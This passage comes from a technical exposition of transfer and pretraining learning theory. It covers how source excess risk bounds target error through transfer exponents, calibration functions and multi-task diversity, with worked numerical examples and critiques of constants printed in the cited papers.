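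| Best pretraining representation | How well φ* suits the target task | A different pretraining task or population |

More pretraining data from the same population reduces only the transferred error. Suppose B = 1, the transferred error is N^(-1/2), head(n) is n^(-1/2), TV is 0.02 and the floor is 0.03. With a million pretraining examples and 400 labels, the transferred error is 0.001, the head term is 0.05, the TV term is 0.08 and the floor is 0.03, for a total of 0.161. A hundred times as much pretraining data would lower the total by 0.0009, while 1,200 more labels would lower it by 0.025.

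The number of pretraining examples needed before labels become the bottleneck depends on the pretraining rate. With α = 1/2 and all constants equal to 1, the transferred error equals the head's error at N = n if the pretraining rate is 1/N, but only at N = n² if the rate is N^(-1/2). For 1,000 labels, that means 1,000 pretraining examples at the faster rate and a million at the slower one.

### Context encoders and masked autoencoders

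Deng and colleagues apply Theorem 1 to two ways of pretraining on images, each followed by binary classification. A context encoder is a network that learns to fill in a blanked-out region of an image. A masked autoencoder, here a deep transformer, learns to reconstruct patches hidden from it. The power is 1/2 in both cases. Theorem 2, for the context encoder, and Theorem 3, for the masked autoencoder, give bounds of the same order:

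E_Q ≲ √(D/N) + 1/√n + 4B·TV + min_f E_Q(f∘φ*).

D stands for the complexity of the pretraining network, which differs between the two architectures and grows with the size of the weights.

A general-purpose bound on pretraining excess risk falls as N^(-1/2), so its square root falls as N^(-1/4). Deng and colleagues get N^(-1/2) after the square root because their pretraining rate is 1/N, which depends on assuming that some encoder and decoder reconstruct every image perfectly.

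Suppose the squared error on an image lies between 0 and 1. Its variance is then at most its mean L, so a network with a small average error also has little sampling noise. For a class of complexity D, the sampling error is roughly √(L·D/N). Because perfect reconstruction is possible, the trained network's average error L is at most about this sampling error. Solving L ≲ √(L·D/N) gives L ≲ D/N. The algebra is the same as for classification with β_P = 1.

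Suppose instead that the lowest achievable loss is L* > 0. The same argument then bounds pretraining excess risk by about √(L*·D/N) + D/N, and the first term is larger once N exceeds D/L*. With D = 1,000 and L* = 0.01, that threshold is 100,000 examples. Beyond it, the bound on transferred error falls only as N^(-1/4).

The visible part of a real photograph seldom determines the hidden part, so perfect reconstruction is usually impossible. The pretraining rate can still be 1/N if the network class contains the best possible reconstruction, which is the average of the hidden part given the visible part. The variance of the excess squared error is then at most a constant times its mean, and a similar calculation gives 1/N. This would fix the pretraining rate, but the proof that α = 1/2 for the context encoder also assumes perfect reconstruction and would need a separate fix.

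### When the shift in inputs swamps the rate

The total variation (TV) term is often so large that none of these rates matter. It makes the bound vacuous when every pretraining image has visible masks and no target image does, but it can also be large when each coordinate's distribution changes only slightly. Suppose inputs have 1,000 independent, normally distributed coordinates, and every coordinate's mean moves by 0.02 standard deviations between pretraining and target. TV is then about 1/4, which makes 4B·TV about as large as B, the highest possible excess risk. Even with the tighter factor of 2, the term would be about B/2.

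A smaller shift still limits the benefit of pretraining data. With B = 1 and TV = 0.01, the shift term is 0.04. A transferred error of √(D/N) falls to 0.04 at N = 625·D, and beyond that the shift term is larger.

None of this means that transfer fails. In the earlier example with two spheres, TV is 1 and transfer is perfect.

### What happens when both losses are squared

The shift term and the square root both disappear in a setting that Tinati and Tu (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training*, analyse exactly. Pretraining can use any sufficiently smooth loss, and least squares then fits a linear head to noisy numerical labels. As N and n grow in a fixed ratio, the target excess risk behaves like

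σ²·p/n + T/N,

where σ² is the noise variance, p is the number of effective features in the ordinary case, and T is a random quantity whose distribution does not depend on either sample size. Both parts fall at the fast rate. With a million pretraining examples, T/N is T millionths, while a square root would leave something of the order of a thousandth.

The link between the pretraining excess risk and the squared error on the target is linear here because both are of order e² when the learned representation is off by a small amount e. The pretraining and target inputs can have different distributions, and the difference only changes the size of T. However, Tinati and Tu assume that the best pretraining representation can express the target function perfectly, so there is no error floor. Their result is also asymptotic, so it does not show how large N and n must be for it to be accurate.

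Fleissner, Ghoshdastidar and Kpotufe (2026), in *An Analysis of Self-Supervised Pre-training with Dependent Samples*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They treat the representation as a k-dimensional subspace of a larger feature space and split the target excess risk into the error from learning the head, a representation error and an approximation error. The representation error is at most a constant times k times the squared distance between the learned subspace and the right one. That distance typically falls as N^(-1/2), so its square falls as 1/N.

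An exact limit also determines when pretraining is worth doing. *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining* (2024) had addressed this question with upper bounds. Its bound for pretraining is of order √(C_Φ/N) + √(C_Ψ/n), where C_Φ and C_Ψ are the complexities of the representations and the heads, and N and n are the numbers of unlabelled and labelled examples. Its bound for learning from labels alone is of order √(C_Φ∘Ψ/n), where C_Φ∘Ψ is the complexity of the two combined. If C_Φ is 10,000, C_Ψ is 100 and the combined complexity is 10,100, then with a million unlabelled and 10,000 labelled examples the bounds are about 0.2 and 1, leaving out constants. But because these are only upper bounds, the higher one does not prove that learning from labels alone does worse.

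Tinati and Tu compare the limits themselves. Learning from labels alone has a leading term of σ²·p₀/n, where p₀ is the number of parameters that the labels must then determine. Pretraining wins on average when N/n exceeds

(average of T) / (σ²·(p₀ − p)),

under a technical condition that lets them compare averages.

In one example, the pretraining data are pairs of altered views of the same item, and coordinate i has correlation 1/i between the two views. When the representation keeps one feature, the threshold for the ratio of unlabelled to labelled examples is 6/σ² for any input dimension, where σ² is the noise variance. With a noise variance of 1, pretraining helps once there are more than six times as many unlabelled examples as labelled ones. With ten features, the threshold rises to about 286.

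The same calculation shows how loose upper bounds can be. In a model where a few hidden factors generate the inputs, let S be the largest of 1, the norm of the matrix that maps factors to inputs, and the norm of the target coefficients. According to Tinati and Tu, the pretraining term in the bound from *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining* grows at least as fast as S^16, while the true term grows no faster than S². At S = 2, ignoring constants, these are 65,536 and 4. Both terms have the same rate in N, so anyone who used the looser bound to decide how much data to collect could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

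### What counts as a source example?

Pretraining often uses several altered copies of each image, and these copies are not independent. With 10,000 photographs and 16 copies of each, N could be 10,000 or 160,000. Fleissner and colleagues compare pooling all the copies with a baseline that uses one copy of each photograph to keep the data independent. Their error bound for pooling is never worse than the baseline's.

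The size of the improvement depends on the alteration. For solarization, which shifts each pixel by an amount that depends on its brightness, the bound on subspace distance shrinks by the square root of the number of copies once there are enough photographs. Sixteen copies then cut that bound by a factor of 4 and the bound on the target's squared error by a factor of 16, as if N were 160,000. Masking can give a similar improvement, but with far more masks than input dimensions, the representation may lose the features that the target task needs.

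### Slow sources and missing features

If the source rate is slow, the target rate will be slow even with a good power. *Deep Transfer Learning* (Jiao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) allows the shared features to be any sufficiently smooth functions of d input variables, and the source part of its bound falls only as N^(-1/(2(d+2))). With ten inputs, that is N^(-1/24), so halving it takes about 17 million times as much data.

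Jiao and colleagues replace the fixed error in Deng and colleagues' bound with one that shrinks toward zero as target labels are added. If the source features do not capture everything the target task needs, a second network learns the missing part directly from the labelled target data. When nothing is missing, the target part of the bound falls as n^(-1/2). When the missing part depends on d* combinations of the inputs, the rate slows to n^(-1/(2(d*+3))). For d* = 2 this is n^(-1/10), so halving the error term takes 1,024 times as many labels. At this rate, a small fixed error may be the lower of the two for any realistic number of labels.

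## Where does a fractional exponent come from?

If a model a small distance t from the best one has source excess risk of order t^a and target excess risk of order t^b, then its target excess risk is of order (source excess risk)^(b/a), and ρ = a/b. The power b/a is below 1 whenever source excess risk vanishes faster than target excess risk as the model approaches the optimum. This happens if few source inputs fall where the model is wrong, or if source labels there are almost equally likely to be either class. It also happens if the two tasks use different losses, or if the best source model is not the best target model.

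### Thin source data near the boundary

In the earlier example from Hanneke and Kpotufe where source inputs are rare just above the cut-off, the exponent depends only on where the inputs lie. The simplest version has inputs between 0 and 1 and a true cut-off of 0, so that every label is positive. Target inputs are uniform, and source inputs have density 2s at the point s. The model with cut-off t then has

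E_Q = t and E_P = ∫₀ᵗ 2s ds = t².

The exponent is again 2, and a source error of 0.0001 goes with a target error of 0.01.

On average, one of 10,000 source examples lies below 0.01, compared with 100 of 10,000 target examples. Without noise, a sample rules out only the cut-offs above its smallest input. The median of that smallest input is about 0.008 for 10,000 source examples and about 0.00007 for 10,000 target examples.

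More generally, let the source density be γ·s^(γ−1) for some γ > 0. Source error is then t^γ while target error is still t, so γ is a transfer exponent. The same argument as before proves that no smaller exponent works.

| γ | Source density near the cut-off | Target error when source error is 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Grows without limit | 0.00000001 |
| 1 | Constant | 0.0001 |
| 2 | Falls in proportion to distance | 0.01 |
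| 4 | Falls as the cube of distance | 0.1 |

Hanneke and Kpotufe point out that the example isn't special to thresholds, since all that matters is how fast the source density falls relative to the target density. Straight lines through the origin in the plane give another example. Rotating the true line by a small angle mislabels two thin wedges. If the source density is proportional to the angle from the true line, the share of source inputs in the wedges is proportional to the square of the rotation angle. If the target inputs are evenly spread, their share is proportional to the rotation angle itself, so again ρ = 2.

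The density need not follow a power at all. Suppose the share of source inputs below t is e^(1−1/t), which falls faster than any power of t. A source error of ε then allows a target error of

1/(1 + ln(1/ε)),

which is 0.098 at ε = 0.0001 and still 0.051 at ε = 0.00000001. There is no floor, since the target error does go to zero, but no finite ρ describes it. If instead the source has no inputs at all below some point a, the floor is a. In their 2026 paper, Hanneke and Kpotufe themselves call the polynomial form of the transfer exponent arbitrary.

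For a real dataset, a value of ρ is an assumption about the source density very close to the boundary. This assumption is difficult to check when low density there makes ρ large, because few source examples fall in that region.

### When source data teach faster than target data

When γ is below 1, source inputs concentrate around the cut-off, which produces super-transfer. At γ = 1/2, 1% of source inputs lie within 0.0001 of the cut-off, compared with 0.01% of target inputs. Target error falls as N^(-1/γ), or N^(-2) here, so 1,000 source examples give an error on the order of a millionth, while 1,000 target examples would give about a thousandth. This is hard to arrange in practice because the source data must be concentrated around a cut-off that nobody knows yet.

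Cleaner source labels can have the same effect, and they don't require knowing where the boundary is. Let source and target inputs both be uniform, and let source labels be noiseless. On the target, let an input at distance s above the cut-off be positive with probability (1 + s)/2, so that labels near the cut-off are almost coin tosses. An error at s then costs only s in target risk. The model with cut-off t has

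E_P = t and E_Q = ∫₀ᵗ s ds = t²/2,

which gives ρ = 1/2. The noise exponents are β_P = 1 and β_Q = 1/2, and by the earlier formula for effective sample size, N source examples are worth about N³ target examples. A hundred clean labels are about as useful as a million noisy ones, leaving out constants.

A hundred clean labels are enough to locate the cut-off to within about 0.01. With n noisy labels, about nt lie within t of the cut-off, and each of these is more likely to be right than wrong by only an amount of order t. Detecting a bias of size t takes about 1/t² labels. Setting nt equal to 1/t² gives an uncertainty of about n^(-1/3) in the cut-off, so it takes about a million noisy labels to match the precision of a hundred clean ones.

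### Label noise in the source

If the labels swap roles, so that the source is noisy and the target is clean, then E_P = t²/2 and E_Q = t. Now ρ = 2, although source and target inputs have the same distribution. To separate the part of the exponent that comes from the inputs from the part that comes from the labels, Hanneke and Kpotufe define a marginal transfer exponent. This is a number γ > 0 for which some constant C_γ satisfies

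C_γ · P_X(h ≠ g_P) ≥ Q_X(h ≠ g_P)^γ for every h in H.

The transfer exponent relates how often h disagrees with the best source model on source inputs to how often they disagree on target inputs. In the thin-density example, it equals the γ in the density.

If g_P is also optimal on the target and the source satisfies the noise condition with exponent β_P, then ρ ≤ γ/β_P. The proof has three steps:

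- E_Q(h) ≤ Q_X(h ≠ g_P), because h can do worse than g_P only on inputs where they differ.
- Q_X(h ≠ g_P) ≤ (C_γ · P_X(h ≠ g_P))^(1/γ), by the definition of γ.
- P_X(h ≠ g_P) ≤ c · E_P(h)^β_P, which is the noise condition.

Together they give

E_Q(h) ≤ (C_γ · c)^(1/γ) · E_P(h)^(β_P/γ),

so the transfer power is at least β_P/γ. Hanneke and Kpotufe print a different constant, which does not follow from their definition and leaves out c, but the exponent is right.

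Noise and thin data can occur together. Let the source density be 2s, let an error at s add s to the source risk, and keep the target uniform and clean. Source excess risk is then 2t³/3, so ρ = 3. The formula gives the same value, since the disagreement on the source is t², so β_P = 2/3 and γ/β_P = 2/(2/3) = 3. A source excess risk of 0.0001 now corresponds to a target error of 0.053, compared with 0.01 when the source labels were clean.

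Noise in the source hurts twice, because it slows learning on the source and also weakens the link. Putting ρ = γ/β_P into the earlier rate gives a target error of order

N^(−β_P/((2−β_P)γ)).

With γ = 1, the rate is N^(-1) for clean labels, N^(-1/3) at β_P = 1/2 and N^(-1/7) at β_P = 1/4. At β_P = 0, the bound gives no guarantee. If source labels in some region are random with equal probability, a model can be wrong throughout that region without increasing its source risk, and nothing then limits its error on a target where those labels are clean.

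But γ/β_P is only an upper bound on ρ and can be far too pessimistic. Suppose source and target share the same uniform inputs and noise, and an error at s has weight s in the excess risk. Their excess risks are identical, so ρ = 1, while γ/β_P = 2. The exponent ρ reaches the bound when target labels are clean exactly where source labels are noisy. Hanneke and Kpotufe construct such a region to test how tight the bound is.

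Although ρ is sharper, Hanneke and Kpotufe use γ because it does not depend on the unknown target labels, and unlabelled target inputs are often cheap. They use these inputs to choose between two sources, or to decide how many labels to buy from each distribution. The inequality ρ ≤ γ/β_P is a theorem, but the values of γ and β_P for any actual dataset are still assumptions.

### From squared error to a classification loss

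In pretraining, the exponent can be 1/2 even with plenty of data near every boundary and no label noise, because the source and target tasks use different losses. If a representation is off by a small amount e, the squared error on the source task rises by about e², while the classification loss on the target task can rise by about e.

Deng and colleagues turn this into a proof for the context encoder. The decoder is a matrix W that maps features to pixels, and the classification head is a vector θ that maps features to a score. They assume a Lipschitz classification loss, so a change of 1 in the score changes the loss by at most some number G. They also assume realizability, which means that some encoder φ* and decoder W* reconstruct every image perfectly. All averages below are over pretraining inputs.

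Let θ* be the best head on φ*. With a head θ on the learned representation φ̂, the classification risk exceeds that of θ* on φ* by at most G times the average of |θ·φ̂ − θ*·φ*|. An average is at most the square root of the average square. Choosing θ to minimise the average square leaves

classification gap ≤ G · √(θ*ᵀ M θ*),

where the matrix M measures the part of φ* that no linear function of φ̂ can predict.

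The same matrix determines the pretraining loss. Since W*φ* equals the full image, the excess squared error of φ̂ with its best decoder is the average squared distance between its reconstruction and W*φ*. This is the trace of W* M W*ᵀ, which is at least s times the largest eigenvalue of M, where s is the smallest eigenvalue of W*ᵀW*. Combining the two gives

classification gap ≤ G · ‖θ*‖ · √(pretraining excess risk / s).

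This is the power 1/2. Deng and colleagues let the heads be as long as the proof requires. For the masked autoencoder, they start with the same Lipschitz and square-root steps. The decoder is again linear, and the head acts on the sum of the features over all patches.

The paper treats the constant as fixed and gives s too little attention. W* has one row per pixel and one column per feature. If there are more features than pixels, W*ᵀW* has a zero eigenvalue, so s is zero and the bound is infinite. This reflects a real problem, because some directions in feature space then have no effect on the reconstruction, and φ̂ can omit them without increasing the pretraining loss even if the classification task depends on them.

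If s is positive, W*φ* equals the full image and W* can be undone, so φ* is a linear function of the full image on pretraining inputs. The best head on φ* is then a linear classifier of raw pixels, which recognises objects in photographs poorly. The proof therefore establishes the exponent in a setting where the best pretraining representation may not be very useful, and the transferred error can be low even when the floor is high.

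Deng and colleagues defend the assumption of perfect reconstruction by arguing that their networks are very large and that the visible part of an image is usually enough to recover the rest. For the exponent, the weaker assumption that W*φ* is the average full image given the visible part suffices. The unpredictable remainder then adds the same amount to the squared error of every reconstruction, so it cancels when one representation's error is subtracted from another's. The excess squared error of φ̂ is still the average squared distance between its reconstruction and W*φ*, and the exponent remains 1/2.

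The square root is also not always the true behaviour. It comes from the Lipschitz step, which allows the classification loss to rise in proportion to the change in score. Suppose the target uses logistic loss, labels are noisy, and the best head on φ* gives the true log-odds of a positive label. At each input, the expected loss is then flat at the optimum, and its curvature is at most 1/4. Changing the score by e therefore raises the expected loss by at most e²/8, which makes the link linear. Deng and colleagues' setting excludes this case because their labels are a fixed function of the input, so the true log-odds are infinite.

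### From log loss to decisions

Language models usually train on log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is −ln q(y) when the model gives probability q(y) to the outcome y that occurs. If p is the true distribution, the excess log loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL/2).

Suppose someone makes the decision that would be best if q were true, and the loss of a decision lies between 0 and B. Under q, it is at least as good as the decision that is best under p. As before, switching between p and q changes the expected loss of either decision by at most B·TV, so the excess risk is at most 2B·TV. If ε is the excess log loss, Pinsker's inequality turns this into

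excess risk ≤ B · √(2ε).

The same bound holds when ε is an average over many inputs, because the square root is concave.

The power 1/2 cannot be improved in general, as a biased coin shows. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.55 and the model gives heads a probability just below 0.5. The excess log loss is about 0.005, and the model predicts tails. That prediction is wrong 55% of the time, while predicting heads would be wrong 45% of the time, so the model's excess risk is 0.1, which is √(2 × 0.005).

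*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) proves a square-root bound for classification tasks that amount to completing a sentence. If a language model's cross-entropy is within ε of the lowest possible, a linear classifier on its features can solve such a task with an error of order √ε.

Such a bound is hard to apply because ε is an average over all the text in the pretraining distribution. If the inputs of the target task make up a share r of that text, the excess log loss on them can be as large as ε/r, and the bound becomes B·√(2ε/r). If ε = 0.01 and one context in 10,000 is relevant to the task, ε/r is 100 and the bound is uninformative. The exponent is still 1/2, but the constant is 100 times larger.

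*On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining* measures source error in total variation, so its bound on downstream excess risk is linear in the source error. In its framework, each input x comes with a hidden variable z, such as the cluster it belongs to, and the label depends on x only through z. Pretraining fits the distribution of x by maximum likelihood. An "informative" condition requires that, up to relabelling of z, the total variation error in the joint distribution of x and z is at most κ times the error in the distribution of the observed data. For a loss between −L and L, the best downstream predictor has excess risk at most 4κL times the total variation error on the observed data.

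This link has no fractional power, but total variation error falls only as N^(-1/2). In the proof, the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions, falls as 1/N up to logarithmic factors, and total variation is of the order of its square root. An exponent is therefore meaningful only for a specified source loss. Here it is 1 if source error is measured in total variation and 1/2 if it is measured in squared Hellinger distance, and the rate on the target is the same either way.

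The general theorem assumes the informative condition, and some such condition is necessary. For example, if x is standard normal noise and z = Ax for an unknown matrix A, unlabelled samples of x contain no information about A, however many there are. The paper proves that the condition holds for factor models, where a few hidden factors generate many measurements, and for mixtures of well-separated normal clusters. It proves a weaker version for contrastive learning, where the model learns which pairs of inputs are similar.

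The paper also shows that the square root can be avoided for factor models followed by linear regression. Its general method gives a pretraining error of order √(dr/N) for d measurements, r factors and N unlabelled examples, while a direct analysis of squared loss gives order d/N. With 100 measurements, five factors and a million unlabelled examples, these rates are about 0.02 and 0.0001, ignoring constants that depend on the strength of the factors.

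### Calibration functions

The same question arises without transfer. Classifiers are often trained on a smooth or convex loss, called a surrogate, because directly minimising the number of mistakes is computationally hard. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) is the classical account of how excess surrogate loss bounds excess 0-1 loss. The function linking the two is often called a calibration function.

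Suppose labels are +1 or −1 and the classifier predicts the sign of a score f. If η is the probability of a positive label at some input, predicting the wrong sign there raises the expected 0-1 loss by u = |2η − 1|. For squared loss (f − y)², the best score is 2η − 1, and any score of the wrong sign is at least u away from it, so the excess squared loss there is at least u². The excess 0-1 risk is the average of u over all inputs, counting u as zero where the sign is right. This average is at most the square root of the average of u², so the excess 0-1 risk is at most the excess squared risk to the power 1/2. The argument for the other losses differs only in how much a wrong sign adds to the loss.

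| Surrogate loss | Excess surrogate loss when the sign is wrong | Bound on excess 0-1 risk for excess surrogate loss ε |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, (f − y)² | At least u² | √ε |
| Logistic, ln(1 + e^(−yf)) | At least u²/2 | √(2ε) |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − yf) | At least u | ε |

The logistic row is the log-loss bound for two outcomes. The hinge row shows that changing the loss doesn't always reduce the power, since hinge loss has a corner where the others are smooth. These powers are proved for the case where the surrogate and the 0-1 loss apply to the same distribution and where the reference point is the best possible score at every input.

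The square root comes from inputs whose labels are nearly coin tosses. If u is at least some u₀ > 0 everywhere, then u ≤ u²/u₀, and the bound for squared loss becomes ε/u₀, which is linear. The noise condition with exponent β covers the cases in between. Let E be the excess 0-1 risk, and split the inputs with the wrong sign at some cost level v. Those that cost less than v contribute at most v·c·E^β, by the noise condition. The rest contribute at most ε/v. Setting v = E^(1−β)/(2c) makes the first part E/2, and what remains is

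E ≤ (4cε)^(1/(2−β)).

The power therefore rises from 1/2 to 1 as fewer inputs have ambiguous labels, so a pretraining loss that looks badly matched to classification can still transfer almost linearly.

### When the calibration inequality is an assumption

For a deep representation, proving such an inequality is much harder, and some papers assume it. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, train a representation f̂ on unlabelled images from both domains. The contrastive part of the objective pulls altered views of the same image together, and the adversarial part makes the two domains hard to tell apart. A predictor then trains on labelled source examples with f̂ fixed. To get from the pretraining loss to the predictor's error, they assume

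average of ‖f̂ − f*‖^r ≤ C · (pretraining excess risk),

where f* is the best representation and r is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the smoothness of the best predictor.

With r = 1, this strong assumption makes representation error proportional to pretraining excess risk. Jiao and colleagues use a logistic contrastive loss, and their remarks on calibration list the squared error |t|² as the quantity that logistic loss controls in classification. Near an interior minimum of a smooth objective, excess risk is of order ‖f̂ − f*‖², which is much smaller than ‖f̂ − f*‖ when f̂ is close to f*. The inequality can then hold near the optimum only if the objective has a kink there or the minimum lies on the edge of the class. The adversarial part might create a kink, but the paper assumes the inequality and does not derive it from the objective.

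The choice of f* is also ambiguous. The contrastive loss depends only on inner products between features, so swapping two coordinates of a representation leaves the loss unchanged. A swapped copy of f* could be just as good at pretraining and still lie far from f*. Jiao and colleagues deal with this by fixing a convention for the coordinates.

Assuming only the quadratic version would give a power of 1/2 and a much higher cost in data. When all the smoothness parameters equal β, here a measure of smoothness and not of noise, their theorem needs about

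N = m^(2(β+p+d+2)/(2β+d))

unlabelled examples before m labelled source examples become the bottleneck. Here p is the input dimension and d is the number of features. With a power of 1/2 in place of 1, the exponent doubles, so the required number of unlabelled examples is squared. For β = 1, p = 10 and d = 2, it goes from m^7.5 to m^15. The first is already out of reach at m = 100, where it is 10^15, so the practical loss is small. But the headline result, that enough unlabelled data leaves only the cost of the labels, depends on how much "enough" is.

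### Different best models in linear regression

A square root can also appear when the best source model is not the best target model, even if source and target use the same squared loss and the labels are not ambiguous. The earlier regression with one input is an example. Source risk has zero slope at the best source model, so a small step away raises it in proportion to the square of the step. Target risk usually has a nonzero slope there, so the same step changes it in proportion to the step itself, and therefore to the square root of the increase in source risk.

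In linear regression, this takes one line of algebra. Let w_P and w_Q be the best coefficient vectors for source and target, and let Σ_Q be the matrix of average products of the target inputs. The target excess risk of w is the squared length of w − w_Q, measured with Σ_Q. Writing w − w_Q as (w − w_P) + (w_P − w_Q) and expanding the square gives

E_Q(w) = (w − w_P)ᵀΣ_Q(w − w_P) + 2(w − w_P)ᵀΣ_Q(w_P − w_Q) + floor,

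where the floor is the target excess risk of w_P. If w has source excess risk at most ε, the first term is at most Λε, where Λ is again the largest ratio of target to source mean squares over all directions. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the cross term, and the result is

E_Q(w) ≤ floor + 2·√(Λ · floor · ε) + Λε.

This bound is a theorem, and it assumes nothing about the link beyond finite second moments and source inputs that vary in every direction. Hanneke and Kpotufe print it without the factor of 2 on the cross term, which makes it false. In the one-input example, Λ = 1 and the floor is 1. At ε = 0.01, the slope −0.1 has a target excess risk of 1.21, which exceeds the printed bound of 1.11. Their bound with a doubled floor is correct, and it follows from the one above because 2√(ab) ≤ a + b.

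For small ε, the cross term is larger than Λε, so ρ = 2 for the approach to the floor. With Λ = 1, a floor of 0.04 and ε = 0.0001, the cross term is 0.004, which is 40 times the linear term but only a tenth of the floor. When the floor is zero, the cross term disappears and the link is linear. The fractional power therefore affects only the final approach to an error that more source data cannot remove, whereas in the other cases of this section it can slow the whole decline of target error to zero.

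The cross term is also a worst case, and it tends to average out across samples. It is positive when w moves away from w_Q and negative when w moves toward it. If source labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise with mean zero, least squares is unbiased, so the expected cross term is zero. The average target excess risk is then at most the floor plus Λ times the average source excess risk. In the one-input example with 10,000 source examples and a noise variance of 1, the fitted slope is usually within 0.02 of zero. The target excess risk is therefore usually between about 0.96 and 1.04, and its average is 1.0001.

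## When does training on many source tasks make the link linear?

The fractional powers so far all came from settings with one source task. The link can be linear when many source tasks share a representation and a loss with the target, as long as the source tasks together use every feature the target needs.

Suppose there are T source tasks with N labelled examples each, and a target task with n labelled examples. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that every task depends on its inputs through the same true representation φ*, and that only the head differs. They also assume that all tasks have the same input distribution and loss, and that the model classes contain φ* and every true head.

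Call the excess risk of a representation φ on a task, with the best head for that task, the gap of φ. The source tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if every φ satisfies

target gap of φ ≤ (average source gap of φ)/ν + ε,

where the target gap is the largest over all the target heads under consideration. This is a link of power one, with constant 1/ν and floor ε. Like representation transferability, it lets the target refit the head. It is linear partly because both sides use the same loss, and squared-error source tasks followed by a classification target could bring the square root back.

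The guarantee for the final model adds the cost of fitting the target head. With C_Φ and C_F for the complexities of the representations and the heads, it is, up to constants and logarithms,

E_Q ≲ (1/ν)·√((C_Φ + T·C_F)/(N·T)) + √(C_F/n) + ε.

The fraction under the first root equals C_Φ/(N·T) + C_F/N. All N·T source examples help learn the shared representation, but only a task's own N examples help learn its head. Adding source tasks therefore cannot bring the source part of the bound below (1/ν)·√(C_F/N). The table below shows this for C_Φ = 10,000, C_F = 10, 1/ν = 10 and no floor, starting from 1,000 target labels and 1,000 source tasks with 10,000 examples each.

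| Change | Source part | Target head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Ten times as many source tasks | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Ten times as many examples per source task | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Ten times as many target labels | 0.45 | 0.03 |

Adding tasks or adding examples per task would each bring the source total to 100 million, but adding examples per task helps much more. This assumes ν stays the same. New tasks that use neglected features can also raise ν, in which case adding tasks may help more. Learning the target from scratch would take about a million labels to reduce its error term to 0.10, compared with 1,000 for learning the head alone.

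### An example with two features

Suppose φ* has two uncorrelated features with mean square 1, the heads are linear and the loss is squared error. Half of the source tasks have the head (0.95, 0.32) and the other half have (0.95, −0.32), so the squared weights are 0.9 and 0.1 in every task. Let e₁ and e₂ be the mean squared errors that remain when the best linear function of the learned features predicts each true feature. The cross terms have opposite signs in the two halves and cancel, so the average source gap is

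0.9·e₁ + 0.1·e₂.

A target that uses only the second feature has a gap of e₂. If the learned representation captures the first feature perfectly, the source gap is 0.1·e₂, and the target gap is ten times as large. No target head of length 1 gives a larger ratio, so ν = 0.1. With a source gap of 0.001, the target gap can be as large as 0.01, and cutting the source gap tenfold still cuts this limit tenfold.

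If the second weight is zero in every source task, a representation that drops the second feature has a source gap of 0 and a target gap of 1. The inequality then fails for every positive exponent α, because C·0^α is 0. It would hold only with a floor of at least 1, and a target model that always predicts zero already meets that bound.

### The smallest eigenvalue

The average weight on each feature doesn't establish diversity. If every source task had the head (0.95, 0.32), the squared weights would still be 0.9 and 0.1, but the source tasks would all depend on the same combination of the features. A target with the head (0.32, −0.95) depends on the combination that none of the source tasks use.

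The head covariance A detects this. It is the average of a_j·a_jᵀ over the source tasks, where a_j is the head of task j. Let M again be the matrix that measures the part of φ* that no linear function of φ can predict. The average source gap is then the trace of AM. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of A, a target head a₀ of length at most 1 has the gap

a₀ᵀMa₀ ≤ trace(M) ≤ trace(AM)/λ,

so the tasks are (λ, 0)-diverse. With the two kinds of source head λ is 0.1, and with identical heads it is 0. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that the same eigenvalue works for logistic regression, up to a constant. With 1,000 inputs and 10 features, the term for target labels then falls from √(1,000/n) to √(10/n), a hundredfold saving in labels.

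The constant grows with the number of features, r, even when the source tasks are perfectly balanced. If the source heads have length 1, the eigenvalues of A add up to 1, so λ is at most 1/r and the constant is at least r. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) assume roughly this balance in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, with every eigenvalue of order 1/r.

As Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning*, an assumption of balance requires the number of features to be exactly right. If a network has 20 features and the source tasks depend on only 10 of them, A has zero eigenvalues and the condition fails. A target that depends on the same 10 features could still transfer perfectly well. They therefore measure coverage only in the directions that the target head uses, which for a single output gives

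μ_F = a₀ᵀA⁻¹a₀,

with the inverse taken only over the directions that the source heads span. In the two-feature example, μ_F is about 1.1 for a target that uses only the first feature, 5.6 for one that uses both equally, and 10 for one that uses only the second. If a₀ lies outside the span, the source tasks give no guarantee.

### When the heads are not linear

*Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions* (Xu and Tewari, 2021) allows the heads to be neural networks and to differ in kind between source and target. Simple source heads can support a complicated target head. Suppose the target head computes m functions of the kind that source heads compute, then combines them with a function g whose output changes by at most L times the change in its inputs. If the learned representation reproduces each of the m functions with a squared error of at most δ, the target's squared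 error is at most L²·m·δ. The link is still linear, with a larger constant. The paper prints L instead of L², which is too small for squared loss when L exceeds 1. For example, a function g that multiplies its input by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100.

The reverse is risky, because a flexible source head can compensate for flaws in the representation. Suppose the source tasks fit linear heads while the target uses the features directly, with no head to fit. Rotating the features leaves the source error unchanged, because the source heads can undo the rotation, but it raises the target error. The source gap can then be zero while the target gap is positive, so no finite multiple of the source gap bounds the target gap.

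With nonlinear heads, diversity can also require very many source tasks, even when source and target heads are of the same kind. In one of Xu and Tewari's examples, a head with direction w maps the feature vector z to w·z − (1 − s/2) when that is positive, and to 0 otherwise. Both vectors have length at most 1, so for small s the output is nonzero only when z points in almost the same direction as w. The number of well-separated directions grows exponentially with the number of features, and training on source tasks gives little information about directions that none of them uses. With fewer than exponentially many source tasks, some representation has zero source gap and a target gap of s²/32.

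This rules out a finite constant without a floor, but the floor can be small. The output of such a head never exceeds s/2, so predicting zero everywhere gives an error of at most s²/4. At s = 0.1, the theorem guarantees a failure of about 0.0003, while the zero predictor's error is at most 0.0025.

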